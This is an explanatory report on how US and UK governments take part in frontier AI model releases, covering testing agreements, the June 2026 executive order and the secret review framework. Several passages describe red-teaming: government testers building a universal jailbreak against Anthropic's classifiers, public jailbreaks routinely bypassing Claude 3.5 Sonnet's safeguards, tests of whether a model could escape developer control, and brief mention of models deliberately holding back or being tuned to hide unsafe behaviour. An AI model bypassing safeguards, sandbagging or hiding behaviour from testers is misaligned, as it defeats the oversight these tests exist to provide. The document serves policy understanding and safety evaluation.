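# How governments take part in decisions to release frontier AI models

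## What part can a government play in releasing an AI model?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, usually called labs, develop these models; Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the best known. A lab decides when its model is ready and who may use it, but since 2023 governments have taken a growing part in these decisions. Officials may test a model before the public can use it, ask the lab for changes, or try to influence the release date. In June 2026 the United States made Anthropic suspend two models within days of their launch.

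### From the end of training to general release

Training produces a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, which determine how the model responds to what a user types. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model. When training ends, only the lab has the weights.

The lab's staff then test what the model can do by running evaluations, which are scored sets of tasks, on subjects such as finding flaws in software. They also carry out red-teaming, in which people play the attacker and look for harmful or unexpected behaviour.

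The results help the lab decide on safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring that keep a model from helping with harmful tasks. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, is an example. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), it passes certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. It does the same with some requests about distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers. Safeguards can therefore protect a lab's business as well as the public, and *Behold Mythos!*, a commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, objects to Anthropic weakening the model for developers who might compete with it.

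A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful tasks, so testers take it more seriously than a trick that gets one answer. Labs can tighten their filters in response, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* reports that a later, stricter filter also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

Before general release, a lab may have outsiders test the model, which is called pre-deployment testing. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Axios that Fable 5 had gone through internal evaluations, internal red-teaming and attacks by external testers. Pre-deployment testing is the natural stage for a government institute to take part, because the model is finished but the lab can still change the safeguards. In practice these steps overlap, and a lab may repeat them several times before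 its managers decide that the remaining risk is acceptable.

General release means that any customer can use the model. Many labs stage the release, starting with a small group of users and widening access later. Anthropic did something similar in June, when it released Claude Mythos 5 to a limited group and Fable 5 to everyone. The two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic's technical report shows Fable 5 scoring close to Mythos 5 when its filters are not triggered, and close to Opus 4.8 when they are. A government tester therefore needs to know which version it has received, because a test of the guarded version measures the safeguards and may reveal little about what the model could do without them.

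A government can enter at any of these points:

| Stage | What a government can do there |
|---|---|
| Training | Require the lab to report the training run and how it protects the weights |
| Internal evaluation | Ask for the results, or publish guidance on how to measure dangerous abilities |
| Safeguards | Try to break them and tell the lab what got through |
| Staged release | Ask for early access, or help to choose the first users |
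| General release | Let it go ahead, postpone it or forbid it |
| After release | Test the model again, or order the lab to withdraw it |

### Why governments want to act before release

The lab knows far more about its model than anyone else does. It has the weights, the training records, the versions without safeguards and unpublished test results. An outsider with a customer account sees only the finished product. In November 2023, Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said that only the companies developing new models had been testing them, and that the public should not rely on companies to "mark their own homework" (UK government, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*).

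Labs publish some of what they know in system cards, which are technical reports on how they developed and tested a model, but they choose what goes into them. The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, reviewed the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and compared it with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* assesses the card's transparency and how far a reader could verify the reporting, but does not set out to evaluate the models themselves. An outside reviewer can hardly do more without access to the models.

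Governments also keep some information secret. Intelligence agencies know about threats that they cannot describe to a company, and some of their tests are classified. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the Trump administration would show only selected companies its framework for vetting models before release. Officials may therefore lack the lab's knowledge of a model, the lab may not know why they are worried about it, and the public has neither kind of information.

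The other reason for acting early is that release is hard to undo. Most American frontier models run on computers that the lab owns or rents, and customers reach them over the internet, so the lab can add a filter overnight or switch the model off. But withdrawing a model takes the service away from customers who built products on it, and cannot undo what people have already done with it, such as finding a flaw in a bank's software.

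An open-weight release is almost impossible to reverse. The developer publishes the model's weights for anyone to download, and users can then copy the files, run them on their own machines and train the model further, which can remove its safeguards. The developer can delete the original download page, but not the copies. Officials can still study such a model, and the American testing centre, CAISI, has assessed several from China, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. These assessments can warn buyers or inform policy, but they come too late to change what people have already downloaded.

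A developer can also release a model in stages. According to the list of publications from NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and published its weights afterwards. An interval like that is the last chance for a government with authority over the developer to prevent the weights from being distributed permanently.

### How governments came to be involved

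In July 2023 seven companies made voluntary commitments at the request of the Biden White House. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised internal and external red-teaming for major public releases, covering biological, chemical, radiological and cyber risks as well as a model's capacity to copy itself. They also promised to share information about dangerous capabilities with governments and each other, publish reports on their models, and give access to unreleased weights only to staff who needed it for their jobs.

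These promises had a narrow scope. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the commitments about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, so a model that only matched its rivals was not covered. Independent experts could do the external testing instead of the government. Eight more companies joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

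On 30 October 2023, President Biden added a legal duty with Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023). The order instructed the Commerce Department to make companies report on their largest models. Until the department set its own criteria, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies would have to describe their training plans, say who held the model weights and how they protected them, and share their red-teaming results. The section on reporting gave officials no power to stop a release.

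Three days later, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, governments took on a role in the testing itself. Ten countries and the European Union agreed with leading AI companies that models should be tested both before and after deployment. China was not part of this group. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) states that governments have an increasing role in ensuring external evaluations happen, but leaves the means to each country's laws. Britain launched an AI Safety Institute at the summit, and its first task was to prepare for the models due the following year. Richard Marles, the Australian deputy prime minister, welcomed voluntary commitments but warned that they would mean little without more accountability.

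The American reporting duty ended on 20 January 2025, when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office, through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The government's testing institute continued under a new name, and in 2026 the same administration moved back towards pre-deployment testing.

Six public bodies now do most of this work:

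- CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, makes voluntary agreements with labs and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as hacking and chemical weapons. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and since 2026 its official name has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).
- UK AISI is the institute that Britain launched at Bletchley, now called the AI Security Institute, and it tests frontier models for the British government.
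- The National Security Agency (NSA) is the US electronic intelligence agency, and its director decides which models count as especially dangerous for hacking under an executive order of June 2026.
- The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) is the White House office for cybersecurity policy, and its head advises on those decisions.
- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online services and runs the filing procedure that many public AI services must complete.
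- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.

### Six degrees of involvement

Government involvement runs from receiving a report to ordering a model off the market. It helps to separate six degrees:

- Being told: the lab gives the government information, as Executive Order 14110 would have had the developers of the largest models do.
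- Testing: officials examine the model themselves, as the American and British institutes did in a joint pre-deployment test.
- Advising: officials recommend a practice and the lab may ignore them, as with CAISI's draft guidance on measuring how much a model adds to what a person could do unaided.
- Setting conditions: the release goes ahead on altered terms, for instance with officials helping to choose the organisations that get the model first.
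- Delaying: the lab holds back a finished model for a time, for instance while officials complete a review.
- Forbidding or recalling: the government stops a release or reverses it, as when Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026 after an export-control directive, an event noted in Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a software vendor's archive page.

The order is only a rough guide to how much a lab gives up. A condition that removes half of a model's customers may hurt the lab more than a week's delay. The degrees also overlap, because a test usually produces advice, and a lab may take advice more seriously from an agency that could delay its release.

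### Power and legal backing

How much a government can do to a release is a separate question from whether a law, a contract or only pressure backs its involvement, though public debate often confuses the two. The 2023 reporting duty was at the lowest of the six degrees of involvement, but it was based on the Defense Production Act, a statute that gives the president powers over industry. The voluntary commitments of the same year extended further, to testing, but were backed only by a public promise. The June 2026 directive combined the strongest degree of involvement with the legal force of export controls.

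Contracts and other written agreements lie in between. CAISI tests models under agreements that labs sign voluntarily. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new ones with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Such an agreement can also protect the lab, for instance by limiting what officials may do with its secrets.

Executive order 14409, of June 2026, is harder to classify. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes a voluntary review in which the government gets 30 days to examine a model before other trusted partners, the organisations that get a model before general release. The White House's text of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, rules out using the section on this review to create mandatory preclearance, a legal requirement to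 obtain approval before release. But Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026) that only handing over access is optional. A lab cannot decline the NSA's judgement of its model, he argued, and the agency applies the label through a classified test that the developer can neither see nor contest.

Companies can also make their promises to a government in a formal public accord. In September 2026, six companies signed a White House accord on safety that President Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page text that provides for outside evaluators and independent board oversight but leaves the companies to police themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it and called it only "a start".

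A lab can legally refuse a voluntary request, but it may still have reason to agree if it sells to the government, needs its permission to export or fears a stricter law. Conversely, a legal power has little effect if officials lack the staff or the will to use it.

People disagree about how government involvement affects the quality of testing, the independence of labs and the timing of releases. Testing improves if officials find dangers that labs miss, but it suffers if a hurried or secret review only gives a model the government's approval. A company that needs officials' goodwill may let them make decisions that are legally its own, although any safety rule is meant to limit labs' freedom to some degree. The timing of releases can become political if it depends on a lab's relationship with the administration or on rivalry with China, rather than on whether the model is safe enough to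 release.

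## How do voluntary testing agreements work?

A lab that shows an unreleased model to a government institute usually does so under a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of what each side intends to do. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, describes the first two American memoranda as not legally binding, so neither side could sue the other for ignoring one. Britain started less formally, with a promise three chief executives made at a meeting.

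### From a promise to written terms

In May 2023 Rishi Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), he persuaded each of them to let British officials test their latest models before release. Sunak announced this in June as a commitment to "early or priority access", and his staff then had to work out what the phrase meant. They asked for the models' weights. The labs refused, because they had spent millions of dollars protecting those files from theft and because other governments, including undemocratic ones, might have asked for the same. Officials soon concluded that they could run their tests through a chat interface and dropped the request.

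Testing on a lab's own computers also meant that the lab's employees might be able to watch. Some researchers worried that a company could then adjust its model to hide unsafe behaviour and pass. As a compromise, the labs agreed to keep no logs of the British institute's tests, and individual testers would not have to identify themselves. The institute presumably still has to trust the labs not to keep logs.

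The American institute made its first agreements a year later. In April 2024 it agreed with its British counterpart to test models jointly and to share research, staff and access to models (UK AISI, *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*). OpenAI and Anthropic then signed memoranda with the institute, which it announced on 29 August. Under the main terms, the institute would receive major new models before and after public release, and would work with the companies on ways to measure and reduce risks (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). It also planned to work closely with the British institute to suggest safety improvements.

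On 5 May 2026 the institute, by then renamed CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit instructions from the commerce secretary and President Trump's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that both partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda.

NIST's 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, mentions several arrangements that the 2024 announcement did not. Labs frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. CAISI can test in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies may take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. The stated purpose has also changed, from offering feedback on safety to "voluntary product improvements"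 and keeping the government informed about AI capabilities and international competition.

Microsoft announced an agreement with UK AISI on the same day. Much of the work the company agreed to is research that isn't directly tied to a particular release. According to Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, the company will work with NIST on methods, data sets and procedures for testing how AI systems fail or can be misused. Its work with UK AISI covers dangerous capabilities, safeguards and how chatbots interact with people in sensitive situations. The British government has signed broader memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian lab Cohere, all of which include a commitment to work with UK AISI. The institute also has a research partnership with Google DeepMind.

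The public therefore knows who the parties are, what they hope to achieve, and that testing can take place before and after a release. NIST summarises the American memoranda without reproducing them, and the summaries omit the terms that would matter most in a dispute. They leave out how many days testers get, what counts as a major new model, whether a lab must supply a version without safeguards, who has to approve a publication, and how either side can leave.

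### The institutes behind the agreements

UK AISI grew out of a task force that Sunak's government modelled on Britain's COVID-19 vaccine unit. It received £100 million in public money, which TIME estimated was about ten times the American institute's budget, and hired well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind to work with national security officials. By January 2025 it had tested 16 models, at least three of them before their public launch. One of the three was Google's Gemini Ultra, and two people with knowledge of that test told TIME that it revealed no significant new risks.

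UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and does not regulate. It described itself as "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026). A British regulator would have little jurisdiction over most frontier labs, which are American. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American group.

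The American institute has been less stable. The Biden administration set it up inside NIST after the executive order of October 2023. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into CAISI. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presented CAISI as a "pro-innovation, pro-science" successor. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, became its director and reportedly lost the job after four days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

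The centre has little money for its task. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, and notes that staff have left. Former officials also told the Associated Press that the centre had recently been asked to report informally to the White House.

NIST's description of CAISI's duties includes no authority over releases. It also makes CAISI the industry's main point of contact in government and gives it the job of opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. CAISI tests companies' products while defending those companies against foreign rules. The two jobs need not conflict in a technical test, but they could when CAISI decides how prominently to publish a bad result.

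### One test, step by step

Two documents explain in some detail how the testing works: a 2024 technical report on OpenAI's o1 model by UK AISI and US AISI (now CAISI), and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), which is mostly about attempts to break the company's safeguards.

Testing can start well before a model is finished. Anthropic gave the institutes access at various stages of development, including access to several early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, a system that spots and blocks jailbreaks. OpenAI gave them a version of o1 for a limited period before release, according to the institutes' report.

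**Materials.** Anthropic supplied models ranging from unprotected to fully safeguarded, so testers could develop an attack on the unprotected version and then refine it against increasingly strong defences. The company also shared internal documents covering the design of the safeguards, known weaknesses and the specific requests it prohibits. Testers could see the classifiers' scores for each exchange, so they knew how close a failed attack had come to succeeding.

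Other labs may provide less. OpenAI's test version of o1 lacked some of the protections planned for the public version, but the technical report does not describe a range of versions like Anthropic's. Neither document mentions access to a model's visible reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Such access would help testers judge whether a model was unable to do a dangerous task or held back on purpose.

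The institutes have tested whether models could help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks, how well they write software and develop other AI systems, and how easily users can bypass their safeguards. The British institute has also tested whether a model could escape its developers' control.

Some tests are questions with known answers. Another model usually grades the tested model's answers, and a person checks the grading. Other tests use the model as an agent, which takes a series of actions with software tools. In the o1 test, the institutes' software sent the model a task description, a list of its tools and a record of its steps so far. The model replied with a command, and the software ran it on an isolated virtual computer and added the result to the record. This repeated until the model finished or ran out of time.

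A model can fail such a task for uninteresting reasons, for instance because it formats its commands badly. The early version of o1 did have trouble with tools, so the testers went through five steps:

1. They tried a small development set of tasks and read the results by hand.
2. They adjusted the instructions and the test environment to fix the problems they found.
3. They ran the full set of tests.
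4. They returned to the development set to reduce the remaining faults.
5. They ran the full set again, reviewed the results and wrote their report.

Without these repairs, the institutes would have mistaken some of the model's clumsiness for a lack of ability. Even so, they expected users with more time to find further ways to improve its performance.

The institutes gave OpenAI their initial findings before it released o1. Anthropic describes a closer exchange, with daily contact during critical phases. Anthropic says government testers developed a universal jailbreak that evaded its usual detection methods, and that it redesigned its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness. Labs have every reason to fix such a flaw. The institutes have published no comparable case in which they told a lab that the model itself was too capable, which would be far harder to fix before a launch.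 Anthropic's example alone does not show whether government testers regularly find problems that labs miss.

The lab decides whether to release the model. UK AISI wrote in 2024 that companies are "ultimately responsible" for the safety of their models. The institutes' report on OpenAI's o1 warns readers not to treat its results as a sign that any system is safe or appropriate for release. The tests had no pass mark, and OpenAI did not need the institutes' approval to release o1.

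### The joint tests of 2024

The two institutes' first published joint test was of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024. They then tested OpenAI's o1 before its release on 5 December. Each institute ran its own tests and discussed methods and results with the other. They compared each new model with models already available to customers, to see how much it would add. Neither NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* nor its *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* gives the number of days the testers had.

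The main scores were as follows, with the best comparison model in brackets:

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|
| US: public hacking challenges solved | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| UK: hacking challenges at apprentice level | 36% (29%) | 36% or 46% (46%) |
| US: improving a machine-learning model | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| UK: software engineering | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
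| UK: general reasoning | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

In the third row, 0% means no improvement and 100% means the most that people had achieved. o1 has two figures because two official documents give different scores. NIST's summary gives 36%, ten points behind the best comparison model, but the technical report gives 46%, which would make them equal. NIST also warns that some of the smaller differences may fall within the margin of error.

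The American hacking challenges came from public competitions, where human teams had solved some within ten minutes and others only after many hours. o1 got ten attempts at each of the 40 challenges, with up to 100 messages per attempt. The 45% is the share of challenges that o1 solved at least once, and its average success rate on a single attempt was 35%. The British used 47 challenges, including 32 they had developed privately, whose answers a model was less likely to have seen in training. Specialists from the NSA and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, read transcripts of the American tests and gave opinions on how realistic the tasks were.

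Neither model was a large step beyond what was already on the market. O1 solved three cryptography challenges that none of the comparison models could, but otherwise performed about as well as they did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about as well as rival models on multiple-choice biology questions, and mostly well below human experts. When the American testers gave it specialised biology software, it did better, sometimes outperforming the experts. This suggests that testing a model alone can miss part of what a skilled user could do with it.

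The scores may also be too low because the institutes spent much less on running o1 than it would have cost to have people do the same tasks. A determined user could pay for more attempts or build a better agent around the model. The institutes concluded that longer tests with more resources would give clearer answers.

The US institute tried publicly available jailbreaks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards, and most of them worked. The UK institute added some jailbreaks of its own and could routinely get around the safeguards. NIST said this was consistent with earlier research on other AI systems, and noted that a company may have further measures against misuse. Anthropic had the institutes' findings before it released the model.

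### What the public learns

The labs disclosed little about these tests. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* says in one sentence that the two institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before deployment. OpenAI's system card for o1 also mentions their tests on a version of the model, but says these were "not included in this report". The institutes published their results four weeks after the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 13 days after that of o1, when customers were already using both models. UK AISI withheld its biology findings in both cases.

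The British institute, UK AISI, often publishes nothing about a test. TIME reported in 2025 that the institute frequently withheld its results and did not disclose whether companies had acted on them, citing security and intellectual property. Some of this secrecy is justified, because describing a working jailbreak would help others use it. But it also prevents outsiders from knowing whether a test found nothing or the lab ignored its findings. The institute has been more open about some recent models, and in 2026 it published an evaluation of the hacking abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

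CAISI announced in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. The figure appears in the text of the press release, not in the quoted remarks from Chris Fall, then the centre's director. The total is hard to check. The sentence before it covers evaluations before release, assessments afterwards and other research, so it is unclear how many of the evaluations took place before a launch. The announcement also does not define an evaluation, so a few days of questions about one subject might count the same as a long test across several.

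NIST's list of the centre's publications accounts for only a small part of the total of 40. The only models with evaluations on the list are o1 and several Chinese models, and including the report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, there are still fewer than ten evaluations. The figure of 40 may well be right, because most tests under the agreements are confidential, but nobody outside the government and the labs can confirm it.

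The Associated Press overstated the change when it reported in November 2026 that the centre had stopped publishing its research. It also reported that Congress had started asking why in August. NIST's list includes an assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which came out in mid-August, and guidance on handling incidents during training and testing, but it names no American model after o1 as the subject of an evaluation. The centre's recent public reports therefore cover Chinese companies' models, and its findings on the American labs that signed agreements stay private.

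### If an institute objects or a lab refuses

An institute that thinks a model is too dangerous to release can tell the lab, show it the evidence and suggest changes. It can also alert other parts of the government, which is fairly easy in the United States because experts from other agencies may already be taking part in the test. The institute cannot stop the release. Other officials may have that power under laws separate from the testing agreement, as Anthropic learned when it received the export-control directive in June 2026.

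The Associated Press compares this with car safety. The US road safety agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. CAISI can run comparable tests on AI models, but it publishes only some of its results and cannot require a developer to change anything.

Publishing an objection would put more pressure on a lab, but it could also lead the lab to withdraw the institute's access. After the argument over weights in 2023, British officials decided that staying on good terms with the labs mattered far more than pressing them and risking the access their work depended on. TIME also reported that the government hoped for investment from the same companies. An institute in this position has an incentive to raise its concerns privately and to avoid demands that a lab might refuse.

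A lab that refused a test would break no law and face no penalty under the published terms, but it would lose the testers' help. Microsoft argues that the institutes and the agencies they work with have national security expertise that companies cannot get elsewhere, and Anthropic credits government testers with finding serious weaknesses in its filters. The lab also could not cite a government test when customers asked who had checked its model.

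A lab that refuses might also lose government business. CAISI has agreed in a memorandum to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, evaluate models for its AI platform, USAi. A lab that wants federal customers may therefore meet the same testers later. The American law firm Taft, advising companies in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, predicts that taking part in the review set up in June 2026 may become an industry norm, and that the government's classified tests may shape future regulation or procurement rules.

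A lab that refuses an agreement only delays government testing, because officials can test a model without one once it is on sale. In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly examined the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Moonshot released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. With a closed American model, testers without an agreement would see only the version with safeguards, and the lab would hear about any serious problem after its customers had started using the model.

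## What did the June 2026 US executive order set up?

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave the government another way to take part in model releases, separate from CAISI's agreements. Those agreements let the lab and the testers decide which risks to examine, whereas the order covers only hacking and gives the main decision to an intelligence agency.

### Why the administration changed course

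Trump had spent more than a year removing rules on AI. After revoking Biden's AI order in January 2025, he told federal agencies in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws, and in March 2026 the White House proposed a single national standard, according to a client alert from the law firm Ropes & Gray.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. According to Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*, the model exposed tens of thousands of software vulnerabilities. Defenders can use such a model to find and repair flaws in their own systems, but criminals can use it to break into them, so officials had a reason to care who got it first.

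Some of them publicly compared the oversight they had in mind to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that must approve new medicines before anyone can sell them. By late May the White House had a draft order and had invited AI executives to the Oval Office to see Trump sign it. It cancelled the ceremony after a night of lobbying by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Sacks reportedly called the draft "just something doomers wanted", "doomers" being a mocking word for people who fear that AI will cause a catastrophe. Trump said he did not want a "blocker" that would threaten the American lead over China.

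The order Trump signed in June was nearly the same as the May draft. The main change was that the government's early access was cut from up to 90 days to up to 30. Both versions ruled out compulsory licensing, so the comparison with the FDA was already wrong in May. A commentator quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the shorter period a very small concession after what Trump had said about the draft, and considered the signing a defeat for Sacks's side.

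### Section 3, clause by clause

Section 3, which covers frontier models, gave the treasury secretary, the secretary of war (acting through the NSA director) and the homeland security secretary (acting through the head of CISA) 60 days to set up the scheme. They had to consult several White House advisers and NIST. The White House text does not mention CAISI, which had announced three new testing agreements four weeks earlier.

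Clause (a) calls for a classified benchmark, or set of scored tests, to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. Officials must also set the minimum score for a model to count as a covered frontier model. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

The NSA director makes the decision after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The order is unclear about what the director decides. The phrase "such a determination" directly follows a reference to the threshold, so on a strict reading the director only sets that threshold. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, a legal analysis, reads the director's power as including decisions on individual models. That reading makes sense because, under clause (b), developers ask the government whether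 their own models are covered.

Officials may share the test results with developers "as appropriate", so a lab may not know in advance whether its model will cross the threshold. The public cannot comment on the criteria, although it usually can when an agency sets a standard. Ropes & Gray adds that a foreign developer would have to give its model to an American intelligence agency, which could raise security concerns in its own country.

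Clause (b) directed officials to design a voluntary framework "with AI developers". Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The word "other" makes the government one of those partners. The framework has to protect the developer's secrets and address the risk of an insider leaking or stealing them. The developer and the government choose together which trusted partners will get early access.

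This early access is meant to encourage secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. Section 2 directs CISA to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, so these groups might benefit. A hospital that can scan its systems with a new model before criminals have it has more time to fix any weaknesses it finds.

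Section 2 makes a clearinghouse led by the Treasury responsible for checking the flaws that such scans find and making sure that fixes reach users. The White House launched it on 14 July under the name GOLD EAGLE. The clearinghouse relies on a 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share information about security flaws. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group suing for documents about the scheme, points out in its *Complaint* (2026) that this protection was due to lapse on 30 September unless Congress extended it. A senior official had conceded at the launch that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without this protection.

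Clause (b) sets no pass mark for the government's review. It also does not specify what officials should do with their 30 days, or what happens if they find something dangerous and the lab still wants to go ahead.

Under clause (c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for the development or release of AI models. Trump probably could not have imposed one by this order anyway, because the order invokes no statute. Just Security argues that the courts would immediately have blocked a permit system without a plausible statutory basis.

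The ban also limits only what officials may do under section 3, and section 5 preserves the powers that agencies hold under other laws. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the administration's actions a "stark contradiction" of the order. They may well contradict its spirit, but clause (c) did not forbid the Commerce directive, because the directive did not depend on section 3. Section 5 also states that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a lab could not rely on the order itself to challenge the NSA's label.

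### When the 30 days run

The government's 30 days come before the release to trusted partners. General release comes after that, and the order sets no limit on how long the partners may have exclusive access to the model.

Many reports confused release to partners with public release. Forlini wrote that labs had up to 30 days to submit a model before "their public release", and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* also described the period as running up to release. Just Security considers such accounts mistaken and notes that the partner stage could last indefinitely, or that a lab and the government might agree never to release a model to the public. The law firm Fenwick notes in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that a model can take more than 30 days to reach the open market.

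Take an imagined model called Heron, whose developer goes through the whole process:

| Date | What happens | Time until the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | The developer asks whether Heron is covered, and the NSA starts testing it | Two weeks (assumed; the order sets no limit) |
| 15 September | The NSA director decides that Heron is covered | One day (assumed) |
| 16 September | The government's early access begins | 30 days (the most the order provides for) |
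| 16 October | Trusted partners get Heron | Four weeks (assumed; the order sets no limit) |
| 13 November | General release | |

The public gets Heron 58 days after the government's early access begins. A customer who had read about a 30-day review before public release would have expected the model on 16 October. Under the May draft's 90-day period, the partners would have waited until 15 December and everyone else until 12 January.

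The lab could lose less time than this, since officials might finish early and the lab could do its own testing during the same weeks. But according to Protect Democracy, labs were releasing new frontier models every few weeks or months, so a rival could release a better model before most customers had tried Heron.

### A framework that few people have read

Officials worked out the details with the largest labs over the summer. The News International's *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report, said at the start of July that an announcement could come in as little as a week and that talks were under way on benchmarks, timelines and access. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. On 3 August, a White House official told Axios that the framework had been "complete by the deadline", but would not disclose what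 was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

The next day, White House staff went over the framework with the industry. Forlini reported that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic attended, along with some smaller companies, but Semafor later reported that smaller and open-source developers were largely shut out. Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that the White House did not plan to publish the text. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* notes that the order does not require the White House to publish it.

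Three people who knew the policy soon told POLITICO that it would not apply to open-source or open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*). The exemption is odd from a safety point of view, because open releases are the hardest to undo. It was easier to defend in August 2026, when open models were less capable than the best American closed ones, but that defence will weaken if open models catch up.

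On 7 August, Protect Democracy filed Freedom of Information Act requests for the framework with four agencies. ONCD replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The group sued on 1 September, having received no documents. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a week later more than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework.

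The government reached an agreement with Protect Democracy that month. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that ONCD nevertheless declined in a later letter to hand over key documents. Six companies signed the White House accord of 29 September: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). But the framework was still unpublished two weeks later, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked whether it would stop labs from sharing models with foreign governments.

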